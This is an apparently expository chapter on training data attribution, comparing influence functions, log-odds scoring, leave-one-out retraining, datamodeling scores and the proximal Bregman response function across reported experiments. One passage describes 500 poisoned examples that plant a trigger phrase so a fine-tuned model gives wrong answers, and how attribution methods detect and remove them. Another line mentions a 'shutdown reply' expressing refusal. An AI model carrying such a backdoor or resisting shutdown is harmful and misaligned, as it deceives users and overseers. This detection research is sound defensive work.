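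A small example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that only one document in the corpus states a certain fact, and that one logit $\theta$, with no other use, sets the probability $p$ that the model gets it right against a single alternative. A small penalty on $\theta^2$ keeps the logit finite. Multiplied by $N$, the relevant part of the training objective is

$$-\log p + \frac{c}{2}\theta^2, \qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}} .$$

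With $c = 0.00218$ the minimum is at $p = 0.99$, where the curvature is $p(1-p)+c \approx 0.0121$. The scaled score of the document for its own fact is

$$s = \frac{0.01\times 0.01}{0.0121}\approx 0.008 .$$

Adding a second copy would raise $\log p$ by 0.004 nats, about half the predicted increase, though both are tiny. Removing the only copy would return $\theta$ to zero and $p$ to 0.5, lowering $\log p$ by 0.68 nats, more than 80 times the score. The objective has a unique minimum with positive curvature, and training reached it. The low score correctly reflects how little the model would gain from a second copy, but it does not help find where the model learned the fact.

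Geertsema and Geertsema show that this comes from a general identity. They define a second kind of sensitivity, the target-response Jacobian $J$, which measures how a prediction changes when somebody alters the recorded answer (the target) of a training example instead of its weight. In a language model, that might mean asking what would happen if a passage had named Lyon, not Paris, as the capital of France. Take a squared-error loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ with prediction $f$ and target $y$. Its gradient is $-(y-f)\nabla f$, and raising the target by one unit changes that gradient by $-\nabla f$. The two differ only by the residual, $r = y-f$, so

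$$\text{influence} = J \times r .$$

The same identity holds for logistic regression. A model that chooses among many classes or tokens has one residual per class, and together these residuals restore the factor $1-p$. An example that the model fits exactly has zero influence, however strongly the predictions would respond to a different target.

They also retrained models after changing targets. On a classifier of handwritten digits that typically gave a training image's correct label a probability of about 0.92, $J$ predicted the resulting shifts with an $R^2$ of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average shift. For influence, the $R^2$ was −0.20, and the predicted shifts were only about a tenth as large as the real ones. Geertsema and Geertsema say this is not a flaw in influence, because it measures sensitivity to the weights of training examples. Their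 retraining changed labels but not those weights, so it doesn't test whether influence predicts the effect of adding a copy of an example.

### Scoring with log-odds

If the factor $1-p$ hides the documents that taught the model a fact, an obvious response is to remove it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, do this by replacing each document token's usual loss, known as cross-entropy, with its negative log-odds. The two gradients point in the same direction:

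$$\nabla\left[-\log p\right] = (1-p)\,\nabla\left[-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right].$$

They tested the change on invented facts, so that they knew which documents taught each fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on documents about functions that always return the same value, or about rules for sorting objects into two queues. Each fact appeared in up to 50 differently worded documents. In one version they added decoys, single lines that copied the test question's format and gave the right answer token, but for a different function. For a fact stated in $n$ documents, recall was the fraction of those documents that a method ranked in its top $n$.

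Standard scores did badly even when the models had learned the facts. EK-FAC, the curvature approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, had a recall of 0.70 with one document per function and 0.45 with 50. With decoys, its average recall was 0.06. Yu and colleagues traced the failure of TRAK, a method that compresses gradients with random projections, to the confidence factor. TRAK multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. This factor was between 0.007 and 0.009 for the memorised documents that stated the facts and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the decoys, a large enough difference to rank a decoy first for every query.

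Yu and colleagues combined the log-odds with scoring each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens. Together, the two changes raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. In one setting with decoys, a plain dot product of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Token selection alone raised it to 0.30, log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and both together raised it to 1.00.

Some of that improvement has to do with document length. The decoys had about 12 tokens and the real documents more than 200, and the standard scores were averages over tokens. With log-odds and all tokens included, EK-FAC's recall in the decoy setting was 0.18 when the researchers averaged the token scores and 0.99 when they added them. A sum is also closer to the effect of an extra copy of a document in training, if training gives every token the same weight.

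A score can have high recall on this benchmark without accurately estimating a change in log-probability. BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, had an average recall of at least 0.96 in all three settings. A low score can also be correct for one of 50 documents that contain the same fact, or for one of 200 copies of the Hal scene.

The retraining experiment is better evidence that log-odds find documents the model depends on. On FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark for tracing facts, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its factual accuracy fell. At the largest number of removals, using log-odds in TRAK increased the fall from 8% to 40%. In EK-FAC, using log-odds and selecting the top ten tokens increased it from 30% to 46%. Selecting the tokens changed the results by at most six points in either direction, so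 most of the increase came from log-odds. But the experiment removes many documents at once and tests a ranking, not the size of any one score.

That size no longer refers to an added copy. Yu and colleagues change the loss only in the gradients and keep the curvature of the original training objective for EK-FAC. In effect, the new score is the slope for an intervention in which training still uses cross-entropy for the whole corpus but uses the log-odds loss for the extra copy. This is equivalent to giving each token in the copy an extra weight of $1/(1-p)$, or 1,000 for a token with $p = 0.999$. The consequences can be seen in the small models above. Both scores in this table are in nats per copy, and the query is still measured by its log-probability.

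| Document | Usual score | Log-odds score | Actual effect of adding a copy | Actual effect of removing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A document, query A | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.085 | −0.095 |
| B document, query A | −0.010 | −0.100 | −0.010 | 0.010 |
| Only document stating a fact | 0.008 | 0.83 | 0.004 | −0.68 |

The log-odds score overpredicts the effect of adding a copy, by a factor of ten for the B document and almost 200 for the document that alone states a fact. The 100 scores in the two-token model also add up to −8 instead of zero. But the log-odds score is much better at predicting the effect of removing the only source of a fact, since 0.83 is far closer than 0.008 to the actual drop of 0.68. The close match is partly luck, because with only two possible answers the model starts at a probability of 0.5. With a large vocabulary it might start at one in a hundred thousand, and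 removal could lower the log-probability by many nats.

The original score was already a reasonable estimate of the effect of one more copy of the document. The log-odds address a different question, probably a more useful one for somebody looking for the source of a fact. Selecting the top ten tokens moves even further from the original question, because the corresponding intervention would train on only those ten tokens of the document, and on a different ten for each query.

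## Leave-one-out retraining and the choices that define it

Leave-one-out retraining means training the model again without one document and measuring the difference. In the small models above, this difference was a single number because a formula gave the best parameters for any corpus. An actual training run also needs initial parameters, an order for the documents and a stopping rule, each of which can affect the result.

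### One removal, several results

In the earlier example, only one document states a certain fact, and training raises a single logit $\theta$ from 0 to 4.6, where $p = 0.99$. If training continues without the document, only the small penalty acts on $\theta$, pulling it back towards zero. After a cold start (training again from the original initial parameters), $\theta$ stays at 0, and $\log p$ is the full 0.68 nats lower.

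A warm start (continuing from the trained parameters) eventually reaches the same solution. But gradient descent with a step size of 1, on the objective multiplied by $N$, needs about 318 steps to halve $\theta$. After 100 steps, $p$ is still 0.976, and the measured effect is a fall of about 0.014 nats.

Without the penalty, the warm-start and cold-start results never converge. If the original training stopped at $p = 0.99$, a warm start leaves $\theta$ unchanged however long it runs, so removing the document has no effect, while a cold start still gives a fall of 0.68.

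The influence score predicted a fall of 0.008 nats, which is close to the result from the short warm start and far from the result from the cold start. Bae and colleagues explain that this happens because the slope describes the neighbourhood of the trained parameters, where a warm start begins. When many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well, which one training reaches depends on where it starts. For a quadratic loss, gradient descent goes to the one nearest its starting point, so a cold start can end up far from the original model.

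Another choice is the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the documents. If the retraining run uses a new seed, the difference between the two runs includes the effect of the seed, which can easily be much larger than the effect of removing one document. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore defines an expected effect, averaged over training randomness, but warns that a stable estimate may need an extremely large number of runs.

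Even with the same seed, the experimenter has to choose what to do with the removed document's place in the order. Deleting the document from the list moves every later document up by one and changes the make-up of every later batch (the group of documents used for one update), which is rather like changing the seed. Leaving the slot empty keeps all the other documents in place, and corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/N$ if the code still divides the batch's loss by the original batch size.

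Replacing a document $z$ with another document $w$ is a different intervention from removing $z$. Koh and Liang show that the first-order effect of replacement is the difference between the two documents' influences, so in scaled scores the log-probability changes by $s_w - s_z$ to first order. In the two-token model, removing an A document lowers $\log p(A)$ by 0.095 nats. Replacing it with a B lowers $\log p(A)$ by 0.105 nats, and replacing it with another A changes nothing.

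Leave-one-out retraining also requires choosing how long to train. Keeping the number of epochs (passes through the corpus) fixed means training on slightly less text, while keeping the number of updates fixed means training on some remaining document once more. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that when a system's own behaviour generates its later training data, changing one example can change all the data that follow. Anyone retraining such a system has to decide whether to replay the old data or let the system collect new data.

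### When the versions agree

Most of these choices stop mattering if the loss is strongly convex and every run converges. There is then only one minimum, and every run reaches it, whatever its starting point, document order or length. The parameters after removal are the response function at $\varepsilon = -1/N$:

$$\theta^\star(-1/N) - \theta^\star = \frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star) + O(1/N^2)$$

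The last term is an error that shrinks as $1/N^2$. Cold and warm starts therefore agree exactly, and both agree with the tangent line to first order.

Suppose the objective includes a separate penalty $R(\theta)$, and the code averages the loss over the remaining $N-1$ documents after a removal. Each remaining document then counts for slightly more relative to the penalty, which adds $\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla R$ to the measured change. This term can be as large as the effect of the removal. It is the same for every document, so it does not change the ranking, but it can reverse the signs of the measured changes.

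For a network that has not converged, the closest match to the slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ comes from comparing two short warm starts with the same document order and number of steps. One leaves the removed document's slot empty, and the other, the control, trains on the full corpus. Without the control, the result includes the effect of training for longer, which Bae and colleagues call a nuisance. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, show how large that effect can be. When they trained an image classifier for two more epochs on all 1.2 million ImageNet images, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679, which is more than any single training image is likely to change it.

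The run should be short because the practical formula includes damping, which penalizes large changes to the parameters. Bae and colleagues compare this to taking only a limited number of steps from the trained model.

### Three parts of an influence claim

Li and colleagues turn these choices into a definition. An influence claim needs a measured behaviour $B$, an intervention on training example $k$, and a counterfactual training process that turns this intervention into a new model with parameters $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$. The influence on a query $q$ is

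$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k^{\text{cf}}) - B(q;\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ are the parameters of the model as actually trained and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness. If two methods share all three parts and still disagree, at least one of them has made an approximation error. If they differ in any part, they can disagree without either being wrong.

Leave-one-out retraining removes an example and repeats the full training run. Influence functions correspond to increasing the example's weight infinitesimally and re-optimising near the trained parameters. A plain dot product of gradients, which many methods that need less compute use, corresponds to taking a single training step on the example.

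To see how much each part of the claim matters, Li and colleagues trained their logistic regression on 20,000 clothing images from the FashionMNIST dataset, with a small penalty, until the gradient was below $10^{-12}$. Then they ranked 1,000 training images for each of 1,000 queries and changed one part of the claim at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

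| Part changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's $\tau$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured behaviour | Query loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Measured behaviour | Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Measured behaviour | Query loss and logit | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.0001 | 0.964 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
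| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 |
| Training process | One step and inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 |

The logit is the classifier's raw output for the target class, and the hard margin is that logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The soft margin always rises when the loss falls, so it gives the same ranking as the loss for any one query.

In a corpus of 20,000 images, one copy has a weight of 0.00005. Near that weight, ranking images by the effect of removing them and by the effect of adding weight to them gives the same order for about 98% or 99% of pairs. Agreement is much lower at 0.1, which is an increase equal to 2,000 copies. So for single examples in a model this well behaved, the two rankings are nearly the same. The measured behaviour and the training process affect the ranking far more.

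The signs agreed less well than the rankings. At the smallest weight, only 78% of images had the same sign under both interventions, even though $\tau$ was 0.980. A shift common to all removals, like the one from the penalty, could be the cause.

Li and colleagues also kept all three parts fixed and varied the size of the change, which isolates approximation error. As the training step grew, the first-order estimate became less accurate at ranking images by their effect on the query's loss and hard margin, but it remained accurate for the logit, which in logistic regression is a linear function of the parameters. The inverse-Hessian estimate also became less accurate as the extra weight rose from 0.00001 to 0.1.

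They repeated the comparisons on a small convolutional network trained on 10,000 colour photographs from CIFAR-10, and describe the patterns as qualitatively the same. That description is hard to accept for the choice of intervention, because the rankings by removal and by an extra weight of 0.001 were unrelated ($\tau = -0.05$) and the signs agreed for only 5% of images, when about half would agree by chance. Unfinished training could explain this, since the query would change by about the same amount in both retraining runs if each mostly continued to train an unconverged network. Reversing the sign for removals, so that a positive number always means a supporting image, would then make almost every pair of signs disagree.

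### Choosing what to measure in a language model

Measuring the exact effect of removing each training example is infeasible for a large language model, so Li and colleagues planted bad data and tested which influence scores could be used to detect it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 science questions with explanations and answers. In 500 of them the answer was wrong, and in another 500 the explanation came from a different question. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is about 0.1 for a random ranking here and 1 for a perfect one.

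The best quantity to measure depended on what was wrong with the data. For wrong answers, the logit or margin of the answer token gave 0.64 to 0.94 across four gradient-based methods, while the explanation loss gave 0.11 to 0.13. For swapped explanations, the explanation loss worked better. With a plain gradient dot product, it reached 0.596, compared with 0.242 for the answer margin.

The loss on the whole response worked better for finding swapped explanations than for finding wrong answers, probably because it averages over all the tokens and few of them belong to the answer. The same could happen with the shutdown reply, since only some of its 58 words express a refusal.

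In another experiment, 500 poisoned examples taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in one kind of context, and it did so on 80.9% of such prompts. TracIn, which adds up gradient products from several stages of training, scored 0.872 with the answer logit and 0.481 with the loss on the whole response. When Li and colleagues removed the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest with the answer logit and retrained, the rate fell to 5.3%. Removing exactly the 500 poisoned examples brought it to 5.0%. With the same logit, the three other gradient-based methods had so few poisoned examples in their top 500 that removing those 500 left the rate near 80%.

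No quantity worked best everywhere. In a test with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, switching from the loss to the logit raised TracIn's detection score from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered an inverse-Hessian method's score from 0.535 to 0.421. All of these experiments test whether a ranking finds planted examples, and a ranking can do this well even if its scores are far from the right size in nats.

### The first comparisons with neural networks

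Most comparisons with retraining report a correlation between the predicted and actual effects of a set of removals. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's is the same calculation on their ranks. The two can differ greatly. Suppose five documents have predicted effects of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 1, and actual effects of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 1. Pearson's correlation is 0.999 because the one large effect dominates, while Spearman's is 0 because the four small effects are in reverse order.

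Neither correlation changes if every prediction is ten times too small, or if every actual effect includes the same amount of extra training. A high correlation therefore can't confirm that a document with a score of $s$ raises the log-probability by $s$. Confirming that requires the predicted and actual values to match, as they did in Koh and Liang's logistic regression.

Koh and Liang also tried a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It had not converged after 500,000 iterations, and its Hessian had negative curvature in some directions, so they added damping of 0.01. They removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn and continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, which suggested that the method could still work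 when its assumptions did not hold.

Basu and colleagues tested how far this extends. They too used warm starts, and began with networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. These networks were trained to classify 150 iris flowers from four measurements. With weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the parameters), the Spearman correlation was 0.97 in a network with one hidden layer of five units. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so they added damping, and the correlation was 0.508. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and it also fell considerably in a network with eight layers.

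The next table gives their Spearman correlations for larger image classifiers, roughly in order of depth. Each correlation is for the 40 training images that most influence the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
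| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The decline with depth is clear on MNIST when the networks are trained with weight decay. Weight decay helped every network on MNIST, but three of the five did better without it on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, both correlations were below 0.15 for each of two test images.

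With 40 removals, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.16, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be chance. For the small network on MNIST, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. It also dropped sharply when Basu and colleagues removed training images with low scores instead of the most influential ones. A correlation measured on the top 40 or 100 examples is therefore weak evidence about the millions of documents ranked below them.

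Basu and colleagues concluded that influence functions in deep learning are fragile, but some of their evidence suggests a problem with the retraining. Their repeated estimates of the actual effect on ImageNet varied a lot, and they suspected that the original model had not fully converged. They suggested removing groups of examples to get a more reliable reference. They also found that warm and cold starts gave similar parameters and similar correlations, which they took as support for the warm start, since it takes less compute. Bae and colleagues disagree. They attribute the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining to five causes, and the gap between warm and cold starts is one of the main ones.

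### Repeating the iris experiment

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, ran the iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

But they changed the experiment by calculating influence from the last layer's parameters only and retraining only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, the last layer is a logistic regression, so its loss is convex however deep the network is. This removes much of the difficulty that depth is supposed to cause. Their result is still a good reason not to rely on the original iris numbers, but it doesn't show that depth is harmless when all the parameters are retrained.

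On larger datasets, they confirmed the earlier failures. Only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation, and performance fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly in the iris network but jumped sharply in the MNIST network, as if the model had left the minimum it started from, which would remove the main advantage of a warm start as a test of the slope.

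They also criticized Spearman's correlation. The predicted and actual effects matched closely apart from scale in one iris network and were very different in an MNIST network, but the Spearman correlation was about 0.85 in both.

Epifano and colleagues also observe that one example has a weight of about 0.0067 in the iris data but 0.000017 in MNIST, and suggest that a first-order formula may not have enough resolution for such small effects. This seems backwards, since a tangent line gets more accurate as the change gets smaller. The actual effect gets harder to measure, because it shrinks as the dataset grows while the noise from training does not. They conclude, fairly, that the failed tests don't show influence functions to be inaccurate, but a flawed test can't show that they are accurate either.

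### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once makes the effect easier to measure. The linear datamodeling score, now a standard test, does this with random subsets. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, set out the procedure:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, in their experiments half of it each time.
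2. For each subset, predict the query's output by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
3. Retrain on each subset with several seeds, and average the query's actual output.
4. Calculate Spearman's correlation between predictions and outputs across the subsets, and average it over queries.

They also show that the result depends on how many seeds the researchers can afford. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. With $R$ seeds per subset, the Pearson version of the score comes out as

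$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where $\rho$ is its value without seed noise. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the median $\lambda$ was 3.43, so even perfect predictions would get only about 0.77 with the usual five seeds. For GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, $\lambda$ was 0.39 and the ceiling is 0.96. Using too few subsets also biases Spearman's correlation, usually towards zero. If predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution with a true Spearman correlation of 0.48, the average result is about 0.39 with four subsets and almost exactly right with 100. A score of 0.4 in one paper and 0.5 in another may therefore reflect equally good methods.

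The linear datamodeling score is a rank correlation, so it doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. It also tests a far larger change than adding one copy of a document, since each retraining run leaves out half the corpus. A method could predict the results of those runs well while getting most individual documents wrong, because errors on thousands of documents can cancel in a sum.

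*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* warns that one badly calibrated score can ruin the result. If one document's score is far too large, the predictions depend mostly on whether that document is in the subset, even if all the other scores are right.

Adding up scores also assumes that each document's effect doesn't depend on what else is in the subset. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that this can discard the joint effects of examples. For instance, if two documents state the same fact, losing either may change little, while losing both removes the fact. No pair of individual scores can then match the small effect of losing each document and also add up to the larger effect of losing both.

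*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) lists two general-purpose tests besides the linear datamodeling score: correlation with leave-one-out retraining, and brittleness. Brittleness tests usually count how many of the highest-ranked examples must be removed before a prediction flips. They are useful for finding examples a prediction depends on, but they don't test the lower part of the ranking or the predicted size of any single effect.

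## The proximal Bregman response function

For a large language model, the response function that gives the influence score its meaning does not exist. The formula still returns a number with a slight adjustment that makes its matrix invertible. Bae and colleagues looked for a different curve whose slope is this number and called it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

### Why the original curve is missing

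A large network usually has many parameter settings that fit its data equally well, so no single setting is best for a given weight $\varepsilon$. The loss can be completely flat between these settings, in which case the Hessian has no inverse. Developers also stop training early, to save money or avoid overfitting, so the trained model isn't on the curve even at $\varepsilon = 0$.

A network that has not finished training can also be at a point where the loss curves downwards in some directions. Suppose the curvature along one direction is −0.01, the query's gradient is 0.1 along that direction and zero along all others, and the training document is the query itself. The score is then $0.1 \times 0.1/(-0.01) = -1$. Taken literally, this means that training on the exact text of the query makes that text less probable. The score is negative because it is based on a step to the point where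 the gradient is zero, which is a maximum of the loss along this direction.

Practitioners avoid these failures by replacing the Hessian with a matrix that has no negative curvature and by adding a positive damping term $\lambda$ to every curvature. Bae and colleagues showed that these modifications are equivalent to changing the objective that the model minimises.

### Building the new objective

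Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at the end of training, converged or not. Let $u_i(\theta)$ be the network's outputs on document $i$. In a language model these are logits, one for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the document. With the sign convention that Grosse and colleagues use, where a positive $\varepsilon$ adds weight, the PBRF is

$$\theta^s(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(u_i(\theta),\,u_i(\theta^s)\big) + \varepsilon L(z_m,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2\right].$$

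The middle term is still the loss on the document multiplied by its extra weight. The other two terms replace the training loss $J(\theta)$.

$D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function lies above its tangent. Here the function is the ordinary loss on a document, written as a function $\ell$ of the outputs, and the tangent touches it at the trained model's outputs $u^s$:

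$$D(u,u^s) = \ell(u) - \ell(u^s) - \nabla\ell(u^s)^\top(u-u^s).$$

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. The trained model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an altered model gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the second token is correct, the cross-entropy loss falls by 0.288, from 1.204 to 0.916. The tangent gives a fall of 0.313, so the divergence is 0.025. If the first token is correct, the loss rises by 0.223 and the tangent gives a rise of 0.198, so the divergence is again 0.025.

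This is no coincidence. For cross-entropy, everything that depends on the correct token cancels, leaving

$$D(u,u^s) = \sum_k \pi^s_k \log\frac{\pi^s_k}{\pi_k},$$

where $\pi^s$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities from the trained and the altered model. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The new objective therefore doesn't reward the model for predicting the corpus better. It penalises any change in the model's predictions on the corpus, whether for better or worse. Bae and colleagues compare this to training on the same inputs with the trained model's own predictions as the targets.

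The last term penalises the squared distance between the new parameters and the trained ones. It matters in directions that don't affect the predictions on the corpus, because the divergence is zero there.

At $\varepsilon = 0$ only the two penalties remain. Neither can be negative, both are zero at $\theta^s$, and the distance penalty is zero only there. The trained parameters are therefore the only minimum, even if training stopped early or other parameter settings fit the data equally well.

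### The slope of the PBRF

The derivation follows the same steps as for the original response function. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, set it out for a general network. At the minimum, the gradient of the objective is zero:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i J_i^\top\big[\nabla\ell_i(u_i)-\nabla\ell_i(u_i^s)\big] + \varepsilon\nabla L(z_m,\theta) + \lambda(\theta-\theta^s) = 0,$$

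where the matrix $J_i$ contains the derivative of each output with respect to each parameter. Now differentiate with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon = 0$. The outputs then equal the trained outputs, so the bracket is zero, and every term containing second derivatives of the network disappears with it. What remains is

$$\frac{d\theta^s}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^s), \qquad G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i J_i^\top H_i J_i,$$

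where $H_i$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Researchers usually introduce it as an approximation to the true Hessian that treats the outputs as linear in the parameters, but for the PBRF it is the exact curvature at $\theta^s$. It is never negative in any direction, because cross-entropy is convex in the logits. With a positive $\lambda$ added, every curvature is at least $\lambda$ and the inverse always exists.

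Multiplying by the query's gradient gives the score that Grosse and colleagues computed:

$$-\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^s).$$

The counterfactual is closer to editing the finished model than to training it a second time. It adjusts the model's parameters to make one document slightly more probable, while penalizing changes in the model's predictions on the corpus and distance from the old parameters. The score estimates how much the log-probability of the query's completion changes as a result. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) gives a similar reading, in which a document scores highly if extra weight on it raises the measured quantity with relatively little change to the model's existing behaviour.

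The difference shows up in the two-token model, whose corpus has 10 A documents and 90 B documents. Suppose training moves $p(A)$ down from 0.5 towards 0.1, but stops at 0.2. Continuing to convergence on the same corpus lowers $\log p(A)$ by 0.69 nats. Continuing with one extra A document brings $p(A)$ to 11/101, which lowers $\log p(A)$ by only 0.61 nats, so the extra document raises $\log p(A)$ by 0.085 nats. Comparing this second result with the stopped model would make the document seem to lower $p(A)$, because that comparison includes the effect of finishing the training.

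The PBRF with $\lambda = 0$ gives $p(A) = (0.2+\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)$, so one extra copy raises $\log p(A)$ by 0.039 nats. The score predicts 0.04, which is close to the PBRF but only half of the gain at convergence. The PBRF treats the partly trained model as if it were optimal for its data, which here would require a corpus with 20 A documents instead of 10.

### Five steps from retraining to the score

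To find out why influence scores disagree with leave-one-out retraining, Bae and colleagues changed the retraining one step at a time until it was equivalent to the influence formula. Each row of this table differs from the row above in one way.

| Procedure | What it minimises, besides the altered document's term | Starting point | Name of the difference from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
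| Cold start | Training loss | Initial parameters | – |
| Warm start | Training loss | Trained parameters | Warm-start gap |
| Warm start with penalty | Training loss and $\lambda$ penalty | Trained parameters | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | Bregman divergence and $\lambda$ penalty | Trained parameters | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearized PBRF | Quadratic approximation to the PBRF objective | Trained parameters | Linearization error |
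| Influence estimate | The same, through an approximate inverse | No training | Solver error |

They reserve the word "error" for the differences that come from approximation. A "gap", in their terms, separates correct answers to different questions.

For each model, they picked 20 random training examples and deleted them one at a time. If the original training took $K$ epochs, the cold start ran for $1.5K$ epochs and used the original batch order for the first $K$. Each run from the trained parameters lasted $0.5K$ epochs. They measured each difference as the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data. They computed the influence estimate with LiSSA, an iterative method for approximating the product of an inverse matrix and a vector.

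| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
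| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a network of fully connected layers, here with two hidden layers. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. The distances aren't comparable between models because the models' outputs differ in number and scale.

The sizes of the gaps also depend on the order of the steps. Bae and colleagues added the $\lambda$ penalty while the model was still minimising the ordinary training loss, so it limited the effects of both further training and the deletion. Some of what they call the proximity gap would probably have counted as non-convergence if they had switched to the Bregman divergence first.

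The only language model in the table is a small two-layer transformer trained for 10 epochs on newspaper text. Its largest gap comes from unfinished training. Its linearization and solver errors are much smaller than its gaps, but they make up about 5% of the five distances combined, compared with about 0.02% for ResNet-20. So the approximations worked least well on the model most like the ones that Grosse and colleagues study.

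A small distance between the PBRF and its tangent line is weak evidence by itself that influence scores predict the PBRF. The PBRF penalises movement, so deleting one example out of thousands may hardly change the outputs, and any two procedures that hardly change the outputs will give similar results. The gaps from ordinary retraining are large partly because retraining moves the model a long way for reasons unrelated to the deleted example. Testing whether the scores predict the PBRF requires comparing the changes they predict with the changes under the PBRF.

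### How well scores predict the PBRF

Bae and colleagues made that comparison on networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. For each deletion, they compared the influence estimate's prediction of the change in a test example's loss with the change each procedure produced. The table gives Pearson correlations, with Spearman correlations in brackets.

| Network | PBRF | Warm start | Cold start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
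| MLP | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.22 (0.35) | −0.55 (0.01) |
| LeNet | 0.93 (0.52) | 0.32 (0.25) | −0.19 (0.12) |
| AlexNet | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.51 (0.58) | −0.16 (−0.08) |
| VGG13 | 0.98 (0.77) | −0.28 (−0.51) | 0.45 (−0.07) |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 (0.76) | 0.02 (0.09) | 0.09 (−0.06) |

With 20 deletions, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.23, so most of the cold-start and warm-start results are consistent with no relation. The −0.55 for the MLP isn't good evidence that the scores predict the opposite of retraining, because elsewhere the paper gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison, and the Spearman correlation is close to zero.

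The correlations with the PBRF are far too high to be due to chance. LeNet's Spearman correlation of 0.52 is much lower than its Pearson correlation of 0.93, which suggests that a few large effects dominate and that the scores rank the smaller ones less accurately. MLPs trained on FashionMNIST and on two regression datasets had similar Pearson correlations, at least 0.90 for the PBRF and between −0.11 and 0.16 for cold starts. Bae and colleagues don't report correlations for the transformer.

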